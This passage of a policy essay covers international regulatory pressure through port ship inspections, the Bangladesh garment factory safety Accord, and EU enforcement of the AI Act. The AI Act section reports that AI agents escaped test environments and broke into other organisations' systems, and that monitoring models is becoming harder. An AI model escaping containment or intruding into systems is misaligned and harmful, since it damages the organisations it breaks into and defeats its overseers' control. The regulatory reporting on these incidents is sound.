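They also ban a ship from every port in the region when inspectors detain it for the third time within 36 months under a black-listed flag, or within 24 months under a grey-listed one. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second at least twelve and a third at least twenty-four. They can also ban a ship that leaves detention without permission or fails to go to an agreed repair yard.

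### What a bad flag costs

Suppose two 15-year-old bulk carriers are identical except that one flies Denmark's flag and the other Tanzania's. Under the 2011 system, five risk points make a ship high-risk. Each ship gets two points for being a bulk carrier and one for being over 12 years old. The Tanzanian ship gets two more because its flag is in the worst part of the black list. It is therefore high-risk and faces about six inspections in three years, while the Danish ship is standard-risk and faces about three.

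The Danish ship becomes low-risk if its operator and classification society both have high ratings, and its recent inspections led to no detentions and found no more than five deficiencies each. It may then go up to three years without an inspection.

This example uses an invented cost to the owner of $80,000 per detention: four days of lost hire at $15,000 a day, plus $20,000 in port fees and repairs. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors detained Tanzanian-flagged ships in 29% of inspections and Danish-flagged ships in 1.3%. At those rates, an owner can expect to lose about $138,000 over three years with a Tanzanian-flagged ship and about $3,000 with a Danish-flagged one. Tanzania's registry would have to save the owner about $45,000 a year to make up the difference.

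But this exaggerates the effect of the flag, because ships registered in Tanzania tend to be in worse condition. If both ships were as well kept as the average Danish one, the Tanzanian ship's extra inspections would raise its expected loss only from about $3,000 to $6,000. The system penalises poor maintenance much more heavily than a poor flag. An owner who neglects repairs also risks a ban, so the cost of refusing in the compliance condition includes the possible loss of the whole region's trade.

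### Whether ships became safer

The large open registries have improved enough to satisfy European inspectors. Liberia, whose flag the Amoco Cadiz flew, is on the white list in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with a detention rate of 4.4% over three years. Panama and the Marshall Islands are also on the white list, and the Marshall Islands' rate of 3.2% is close to Belgium's 3.0%. The white list has 40 flags, the grey list 19 and the black list 10. Most of the flags on the black list belong to small registries, such as Comoros, Togo and Palau.

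DeSombre argues that states, international organisations and campaigners can offset the savings from low standards by excluding substandard ships from the benefits of trade. Registries then have reason to compete by offering standards high enough to keep their ships welcome and costs low enough to attract owners. The white-listed open registries, for example, still offer low taxes and cheap crews, but their ships must be able to pass an inspection in Rotterdam.

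Ship losses have also fallen sharply. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Port inspections explain only part of the decline, because owners also bought newer ships with better navigation equipment, and tankers acquired double hulls. Replacing old ships could by itself lower both casualty and detention rates, so a strong correlation between the two does not prove that inspections work. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, nevertheless treats the strong correlation between its falling casualty rate and its detention rate as proof, according to WorldPorts' summary of its annual report for 2025.

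Comparing individual ships has the opposite problem, because inspectors choose risky ships. The ships they visit most often may also have the most accidents, which would make inspections look useless or even harmful. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections by several regional organisations with six years of accident records. They used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of an accident changes with each factor while holding the others constant. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious accidents, but not on less serious ones.

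Oil companies and other cargo owners also inspect the ships they hire, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of government inspections. In a second paper, *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2008) tried to separate the effects of these private checks from those of detention, the time between inspections and the inspecting authority. Their work supports the view that inspections prevent some of the worst accidents, but it doesn't show that inspections caused most of the long decline in losses.

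The most recent European figures are less encouraging. Inspectors detained ships in 2.99% of inspections in 2019 and in 4.18% (688 of 16,474) in 2025. They issued 19 bans that year, the most since before the pandemic. Targeting risky ships produces a higher detention rate than picking ships at random, but inspectors were already doing this in 2019, so it doesn't readily explain the rise. The Paris MoU's chairman, Brian Hogan, and its secretary-general, Luc Smulders, could find no single type of defect behind the rise and warned that shipping standards may be slipping.

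Some substandard ships may also have moved to other waters. In the Black Sea, where a separate group of countries runs inspections, the detention rate reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The two regions select ships for inspection differently, so the gap between their detention rates is only a rough guide to how the ships visiting them compare.

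### The seafarers' unions

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a group of trade unions from around the world, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. It wanted governments to require a genuine link between a ship's owner and its flag, which would have ended open registries. That effort failed, and the registries grew into the largest in the world. The ITF had more success raising wages on the ships that used them.

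It did so by exploiting the same weakness as the port inspectors, since a ship earns nothing while it waits in port. An ITF inspector boards a ship, compares the crew's contracts with what they have received, and asks the owner to sign an agreement on pay and conditions. If the owner refuses, dockworkers may refuse to unload the ship, or tug crews to move it. An owner who signs may also owe back pay, but receives a certificate that protects the ship from further boycotts. In December 1958, unions in several countries boycotted ships under flags of convenience for four days.

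The campaign later developed into more regular bargaining. Since 2003 the ITF has negotiated pay with groups of shipping employers in the International Bargaining Forum, whose agreements cover thousands of ships. An industry-wide agreement is easier for each owner to sign because rivals must pay similar wages. Sailors did not always agree on how high to set those wages. Unions in richer countries were also defending their own members' jobs, while some unions in poorer countries feared that their members would lose work if pay rose.

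The law limits the ITF's power. Britain, for example, bans strikes in support of workers at another employer, so dockworkers there cannot lawfully refuse to handle a ship over its crew's pay. When the Finnish company Viking Line wanted to register a ferry in Estonia to cut its wage bill, the ITF asked its member unions not to negotiate with the company. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that such action restricts a company's freedom to move within the European Union. Unions may take such action only if jobs or working conditions are genuinely at risk and the action goes no further than necessary to protect them.

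Governments have since taken over part of this work. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 set minimum conditions for crews and allowed port inspectors to enforce them. From September to November 2024, Paris MoU inspectors checked wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships and detained only 30 (0.78%) as a result.

According to a report published by the ITF, flags of convenience still dominate the list of consistently poor performers. This is consistent with the improvement in Liberia and the Marshall Islands, because most of the worst flags may be flags of convenience even if most ships under such flags now use one of the better ones.

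### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

A port inspection threatens only owners who need to use the port. Hogan and Smulders warn that a growing number of possibly substandard ships pass through European coastal waters without calling at a port, and so avoid their inspection system. Many belong to Russia's shadow fleet of ageing tankers with obscure owners and little or no Western insurance. The fleet expanded after Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil over the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

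A tanker that loads in the Baltic and unloads in Asia doesn't need to use European ports, so a ban from them does it no harm. Sanctions have made this worse by closing European Union (EU) ports to Russian-flagged ships. Paris MoU inspectors examined only four such ships in 2025, compared with 79 in the two years before. Inspectors rarely see these tankers, which may be among the most dangerous in European waters.

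European governments therefore began to press the registries. *Європі загрожує катастрофа через "тіньовий флот" Росії* (24tv.ua, 2026) reports that African countries struck hundreds of ships off their registers at the EU's request. Without a valid flag, a tanker has more trouble finding insurers, banks and buyers. Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also allows a warship to board a vessel that it suspects of having no nationality. The British navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel in June 2026, and British authorities have been trying to prove that it falsely flew Cameroon's flag.

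Authorities can board a ship more easily than they can stop it. On 13 November 2026, EU forces in the Mediterranean boarded the Midag and confirmed that it was sailing under a false flag, but let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026). The S&P Global database listed the ship as falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe and had no record of a liability insurer. If the tanker had broken up, those who cleaned the coast might have had no one to recover their costs from.

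Owners responded by registering their ships in Russia, which would protect them. In September 2026, 50 shadow tankers delivered Russian oil under the Russian flag, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels using false flags fell from 120 to 48. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 86 ships that had joined the Russian register since the start of July, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). A Russian flag gives a tanker a real nationality, which removes the main legal ground for boarding it. Russian warships have also begun to escort some of these ships.

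The pressure on small registries thus achieved its immediate aim without making the tankers safer. Cameroon had little to gain by protecting a ship it had never registered, whereas Russia depends on the oil revenue and has a navy to protect the tankers. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 16 November the EU extended its sanctions to shipowners, vessel managers, insurers and financial networks that support the fleet. Some of these businesses may need European customers or banks even if the tankers never enter a European port, which would give the EU leverage over them.

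## Clothing factories in Bangladesh: a campaign that won a binding contract

Port inspectors can detain a ship because it has to come to them. A clothing factory stays in its own country, so foreigners who want to change how it treats its workers usually have to put pressure on the companies that buy its clothes. Campaigners used this approach in the 1990s. In 2013, after a building collapse in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, they used it to win a contract that trade unions could enforce against international brands.

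### The anti-sweatshop campaigns

In the 1990s activists accused Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other companies of selling goods made in sweatshops. The obvious worry was that poor workers would lose their jobs if wages rose. Researchers could test this in Indonesia, where many of these brands' suppliers had factories.

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wages at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or sectors before and after the campaigns began. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the wage change at similar plants that nobody targeted from the change at targeted plants. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation. This was important because the Indonesian government was raising the minimum wage at the same time.

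The campaigns led to large wage increases. Together with the higher minimum wage, they raised the real wages of unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%, according to a working-paper version by Harrison and Scorse. Harrison and Scorse (2005) estimate in *Improving the conditions of workers* that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns had no significant effect on employment, because although some targeted plants closed, especially smaller ones, the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for it. Profits and investment fell.

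The data cover 1990 to 1996, when demand for Indonesian shoes and clothing was growing. The surviving plants might not have hired anyone in a shrinking market. Harrison and Scorse also think the campaigns probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia, an outcome that governments competing for investment fear.

### A draft that few brands would sign

Bangladesh had even more reason than Indonesia to avoid driving away foreign buyers. It is now the world's second-largest clothing exporter, and the industry brings in more than 80% of its foreign-currency earnings, according to AFP's *Bangladesh : les syndicats du textile rejettent l'offre d'augmentation des patrons* (2026). The government had safety laws but often failed to enforce them. The brands relied on their own auditors, who approved factories that later burned down or collapsed.

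Brands also kept safety findings to themselves. In February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka killed 21 workers. Some buyers said afterwards that they had already found safety risks there and stopped ordering, but they had not told other buyers or the authorities, so the factory had carried on as before. This account comes from *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two of the groups involved in the campaign.

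After the fire, Bangladeshi unions worked on safety demands with an international union federation and foreign campaign groups, in the boomerang pattern described earlier. They met brands and factory owners in Dhaka several times. The government sent nobody to the meeting in December 2010, and less than two weeks later another factory fire killed 29 people. In April 2011 the campaigners presented a draft agreement, but the manufacturers' associations and most of the brands did not follow it up.

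Three companies kept talking. Gap helped write the text but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead. It was unwilling to make its commitments binding, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012 after an ABC News story exposed how little it knew about its suppliers. The German retailer Tchibo signed that September.

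The agreement would take effect only once four major buyers had signed. Such a threshold protects the first signatories from paying for repairs while their competitors pay nothing, but it also delays action until enough buyers join. In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 workers, and still no other brand signed. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros instead proposed a looser scheme, which did not guarantee that anyone would publish inspection results and had no binding way to settle disputes. The two sides agreed to meet in Geneva on 29 April 2013 to look for common ground.

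### From collapse to contract in nineteen days

Rana Plaza, a building in greater Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500. The building had been closed as unsafe shortly before, but workers had gone back in. Many of the brands its factories supplied had audited them in the preceding months without identifying or correcting the hazards, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*.

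The Geneva meeting went ahead and set up a committee to write a joint text. When it became clear the committee would not agree on the main principles, the unions issued their own revised version on 5 May and gave the brands ten days to accept it. Campaigners concentrated on H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh. H&M agreed on 13 May, and almost forty other companies followed within days. By early July, 67 companies had agreed.

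The collapse threatened the reputation of every brand that bought from Bangladesh, which made refusing riskier for all of them at once. H&M's decision then put its competitors at less of a disadvantage if they complied, since the biggest buyer would be paying for safety too.

The most troubling objection to calling this a success is that it took more than a thousand deaths. Earlier fires that killed 21, 29 and 112 people had not been enough. But the outrage produced a binding contract so quickly because of the earlier work. Two days after the collapse, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) quoted the clause on legally enforceable arbitration from the existing draft. Without that draft, the brands might well have settled on the looser scheme.

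Pakistan provides a rough comparison. In September 2012, more than 250 workers died at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi, but Pakistan had no similar agreement until 2023. The lack of a draft agreement may not be the only reason, since fewer people died there than at Rana Plaza, but a terrible accident clearly does not produce a standard by itself.

### What the brands agreed to

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and trade unions. Campaign groups signed only as witnesses. A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for the brands and the unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Factory owners had seats only on an advisory board.

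The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had two weeks to write up each visit and at most six more to publish the report, along with the factory's repair plan. Publishing the reports dealt with the problem at Garib & Garib, where buyers had left quietly. However, the public list of factories did not show which brands used each factory, so a newspaper could name a dangerous building but not the brands that bought from it.

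Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs that the inspector ordered, by a fixed deadline. If a supplier would not cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Because all the brands had this duty, they had far more power over a supplier together than any of them had alone. In an invented example, a factory makes a profit of $400,000 a year and needs repairs costing $500,000, and five brands each buy 15% of its output. If one brand leaves, the factory loses about $60,000 a year, or $180,000 over three years, which is less than the repairs cost, so the owner does better to refuse them. If all five leave, it loses about $900,000 over three years, so the owner does better to pay for the repairs.

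The brands also had to agree prices that let factories afford safe working conditions, and could help meet the expense through loans, joint investment or paying for repairs directly. They promised to keep ordering at least as much as before from their main suppliers for two years, provided this was commercially viable. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and were to keep their income for up to six months while their factory was closed for repairs. Each brand paid for the inspections in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

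If a union thought a brand was breaking the contract, it could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose result a court in the brand's home country could enforce. The unions therefore did not have to rely on Bangladeshi courts. *Bangladesh Accord lecture* (2018), by barristers at Essex Court Chambers, described the rule of law there as "seriously wanting".

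The companies won some concessions in return for signing. The draft had required a brand that stopped using a dangerous factory to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh if possible. The unions dropped this requirement when the brands accepted a five-year programme instead of a two-year one.

### The companies' own scheme

Many North American companies preferred a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*. They funded repairs and required improvements from their suppliers, but unions had no role in running the Alliance.

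The University of California (2014) licenses companies to make clothes with its logo, some of them in Bangladesh, and both schemes asked for its endorsement. Its licensing committee unanimously chose the Accord and recommended that the university require its licensees to sign it. The committee objected that the Alliance did not provide for independent inspection and that the Alliance's members might care more about profits than about workers' safety.

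Some importers joined neither. Ahlquist and Mosley (2020) used American customs records to identify companies that could have joined either one. This method also includes little-known firms, which are less vulnerable to brand campaigns.

### Repairs, deaths and two arbitrations

By October 2018, inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations in factories under the Accord, and the factories had corrected about 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. By 31 August 2026, the count had reached almost 294,000 from more than 76,000 inspections, and average progress on repairs was 81%, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*.

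The percentage can fall even while repairs continue, because inspectors keep adding new findings and now check boilers as well as structures, wiring and fire safety. If the 81% average applied to all the findings, factories would have corrected about 238,000 hazards, more than twice as many as in 2018. But hundreds of factories still have hazards to fix.

Deaths are a better measure of success, but harder to interpret. Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* says that deaths from factory fires and building collapses have fallen by more than 95% since the Accord began. This is a campaign group's figure, and one very rare event, the Rana Plaza collapse, may dominate the comparison. The Worker Rights Consortium counts nearly 2,000 deaths from 2005 to 2013, more than half of them at Rana Plaza. If that is the baseline, a 95% fall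 would take the toll from about 220 a year to 11. Without Rana Plaza, the earlier toll was about 95 a year, so 11 would still be a fall of nearly 90%. Government inspections and the Alliance presumably contributed to the fall.

The unions used the arbitration clause twice. In 2016 the global federations IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two fashion brands (Levine and Ambast, 2020, *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*). The federations alleged that the brands had failed to make their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed to prices that let the suppliers afford the repairs. The tribunal decided that it could hear the claims. Both brands then settled, and the cases ended in July 2018.

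These settlements suggest that the threat of a ruling had some effect, but the process was cumbersome. The contract did not say who should choose the presiding arbitrator if the two sides disagreed, which they did. The brands stayed anonymous, so the cases put little reputational pressure on them. Global Labor Justice, which supports binding agreements, calls the system too expensive, too slow and not transparent enough.

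### Whether workers were better off

A factory can become safer while its workers become worse off, for example if the owner pays for repairs by cutting wages. In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) examined how the response to Rana Plaza affected clothing workers. According to their VoxEU article about an earlier version, they used six national labour surveys between 2003 and 2016. They compared clothing workers with a "synthetic control", a blend of other industries chosen to match the clothing industry on wages, working conditions and other outcomes, with separate blends for men and women.

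The results on pay in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* changed between versions. A summary of an early version reports better working conditions and, at first, higher wages for women. But by 2016, women's wages were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the share with written contracts had fallen by 19 percentage points. The suggested explanation was that employers recovered the cost of benefits such as sick leave by paying less to women who earned more than the minimum wage. The published version is more favourable. Nagashima (2024) reviews it in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector* and describes the improvement in wages and conditions as dramatic.

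The improvement in working conditions is therefore more certain than the effect on pay. Neither version isolates the Accord's effect, because after the collapse the government also raised the minimum wage and brands became more reluctant to let suppliers subcontract to small factories.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, could identify cause and effect more clearly because she ran an experiment. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, which had seldom existed in practice. Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 companies, which enforced the rule through a six-month programme, and randomly varied which factories faced that enforcement. The two groups of factories should otherwise have been similar, so any consistent difference between them must have come from the buyers' pressure.

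Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* reports that the pressure made factories more likely to obey the law and improved safety indicators by a small but statistically significant amount. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* adds that she found no detectable loss of efficiency. A committee costs far less than reinforcing a building, so we can't infer from this what the major repairs cost. But the study does show that foreign buyers, even through a scheme run by companies, can get suppliers to follow a local law that the government is not enforcing.

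### Who was left out and who paid

The Accord never covered the whole industry. In August 2026 its successor in Bangladesh included 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers. AFP puts the industry at about 4,000 factories and 4 million workers, so it covers fewer than half of the factories but about 70% of the workers. The workers outside it are mostly in smaller factories, which may sell to brands that have not signed or take on subcontracted work. The manufacturer writing for FashionUnited points out that national and international programmes together have inspected nearly 4,000 exporting factories, but only the Accord gives unions a contract they can use to insist on repairs. Factories that sell only within Bangladesh have no foreign customers for campaigners to press.

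Suppliers complained that brands demanded expensive repairs while still pushing for low prices, which Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, calls the "sourcing squeeze". The contract was supposed to prevent this, but it is much harder to check whether a price lets a supplier afford repairs than whether a fire exit is blocked. In the arbitrations, the unions accused both brands of breaking this part of the deal. Anner nevertheless finds sweeping improvements in building safety. He credits the power the Accord gave workers' representatives, the brands' duty to stop buying from unsafe suppliers and the fact that the contract was legally binding.

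Other labour standards did not get the same protection. The government registered about 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but then began rejecting many more applications. This resembles Revesz's warning that jurisdictions prevented from competing on one standard may compete on another. Wages are still in dispute. In November 2026, after protests closed 147 factories, unions were asking for a minimum of 22,000 taka a month (€160) and employers were offering 15,700. The existing minimum was 12,500, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). The safety contract does not require foreign brands to settle such a dispute.

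### A Bangladeshi inspectorate and a second country

Foreign brands and unions had taken on work that the government would normally do, and factory owners had little say in it. So when the brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, they agreed to hand over its operations to a Bangladeshi organisation. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which brings together manufacturers, brands and unions, took over in June 2020.

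The brands' obligations stayed in a separate contract. Under the International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023), the council's chief safety officer decides which repairs a factory needs, and the brands must require the factory to make them. Factory owners may cooperate more readily with an organisation they help to run. But they also have more opportunity to weaken it than they did under the 2013 contract, which kept them off the committee that chose the inspector.

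A new version in 2021 allowed the programme to expand to other countries and offered a simpler form of arbitration. The Pakistan Accord followed in January 2023. By August 2026 it covered 452 factories and 522,549 workers and had received 780 complaints. In September the International Accord (2026), which now oversees both programmes, announced that a record 300 brands had signed the overall agreement. That month there was a fatal gas cylinder explosion at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka.

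The contracts bind brands only until they expire, so campaigners have to persuade brands to sign again at each renewal. About 220 companies had signed the first Accord by July 2015, but just over 190 signed its replacement in 2018, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. In 2026 the German brand Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP did not renew their membership of the Pakistan Accord, although inspectors had found gates at both companies' suppliers that could trap workers in a fire. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* reports that campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London on the anniversary of the Rana Plaza collapse. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and the brands and unions are preparing to negotiate its renewal.

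## The European Union's AI Act under pressure from abroad

The campaigners in Bangladesh had to persuade each brand to sign a contract. The European Union (EU) can instead require any developer that sells an AI model in its market to obey a law, the AI Act of 2024. Most of the leading developers are American, so for them the Act is pressure from abroad. The American government is in turn pressing the EU to regulate American technology companies less. Some European governments have also argued for lighter rules, for their own reasons.

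Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, warned in October 2026 that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The danger she described is much like the one in the economists' models.

### What developers must do

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every company that supplies one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

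Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect the model against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists such harms, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

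These duties are broad, so a developer may not know how much testing is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets a more detailed standard, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the Code can show that it obeys the Act by following it, while one that doesn't sign must satisfy the AI Office some other way.

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's X, the group behind the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore accepted the commitments on dangerous capabilities but not those on copyright, which concern authors and publishers. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

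### What the Commission can do to them

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these powers as escalating steps that begin with a request for information. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

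ZDFheute's *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?* puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on the company's 2025 figures. That is three per cent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' sales. If proper testing would delay a launch and lose a developer a hypothetical €600 million of business to its rivals, a €400 million fine would not make it comply, even if the fine were certain.

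Losing the European market would be a much bigger threat. If exclusion would cost the same developer €3 billion, a one-in-four chance of it would mean an expected loss of €750 million, which is enough to deter it. But ZDFheute reports that nobody in Brussels is currently discussing such a ban, so developers may think the chance is much lower.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some questions concerned security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring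 of models after release. Other questions went to companies that had not yet published a summary of their training data.

By then the Commission had a particular reason to ask about security, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

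On 6 November the Commission sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest company can fail to report incidents.

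The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission received replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had fined nobody by then, and a spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

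These proceedings can take months or years, and a developer may replace the model several times before they end. The company could still be punished after such a delay under the draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

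The legal powers matter because the Commission previously had to rely on goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting as far as discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). European officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos for cyber risks. The Commission's spokesperson said it would ensure access if necessary once its August powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

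### Whether Europe's rules have spread

In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the EU's planned AI law would probably spread, with some companies changing the products they sold outside the EU and some governments copying the rules. They thought product changes were most likely among large American firms selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for choosing between job applicants. That part of the forecast is still untested, because the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027.

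The duties for general-purpose models do apply, but they only partly meet Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect. The European market seems large enough to keep the main developers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU over the Act, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code.

The EU's capacity to enforce the rules is weaker. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Sixty independent experts advise the office, but the developers know far more about their own models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to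 check a developer's claims about its computing use and test results.

Bradford's last condition, that making one product for every market must cost less than making several, holds for safety training but much less for labels, release dates and reports to officials. Developers' behaviour fits this pattern, although there is little evidence of worldwide change. When OpenAI tests a model to satisfy the Code, users outside Europe also benefit. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the model duties began, so they would probably have done much of this testing anyway. The summaries of training data are more clearly a result of the Act, and anyone in the world can read them, but more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began.

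The steps developers take only for Europe are mostly administrative, such as appointing a representative, answering the AI Office's questions and reporting incidents to it. These steps give European officials information that other governments may lack, but they do not change the model itself. Some products, such as the AI models that Meta and Apple held back, have also reached Europe late or not at all.

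The EU's cybersecurity agency now tests the most important models, but ZDFheute reports that it waited months for access because the United States had temporarily stopped their export. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A developer's own government may therefore be able to block European inspections even if the developer is willing to allow them.

Few governments outside the EU have copied its rules in full. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, while some commentators found South Korea's law much friendlier to innovation than the EU's. South Korea still passed a law, so European rules may have influenced what other countries legislate on more than how strict their laws are.

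### The change of tone in 2025

International meetings on AI had focused on its dangers after ChatGPT appeared. Britain held an AI safety summit in 2023, and South Korea held another in 2024. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, also agreed in 2023 on a code of conduct asking developers to take precautions such as testing for biological threats.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was largely about investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Afterwards Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name, and gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In June, the G7 leaders issued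 a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

Britain's institute kept testing models under its new name, so these changes of wording did not necessarily lower any standard. But they made it harder for a government that wanted strict rules to count on its allies. Kraus suggests that leaders trying to calm other disputes with President Trump became reluctant to press for AI policies he disliked.

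### Threats from Washington

Trump gave the EU reason for caution. In February 2025 he issued an order describing plans to use tariffs and other measures against foreign governments whose digital rules or taxes harmed American companies. His administration then lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. In July 2026, when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

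The arithmetic of the first section's game, in which outsiders penalise a jurisdiction for being lax, also applies here, where the United States threatens to penalise one for being strict. A government that would gain 1 by keeping its rule will give it up if it expects to lose more than 1 in trade. The United States need not mention the AI Act in its threat if European officials believe that European carmakers might lose some of their American sales because of a fine for OpenAI.

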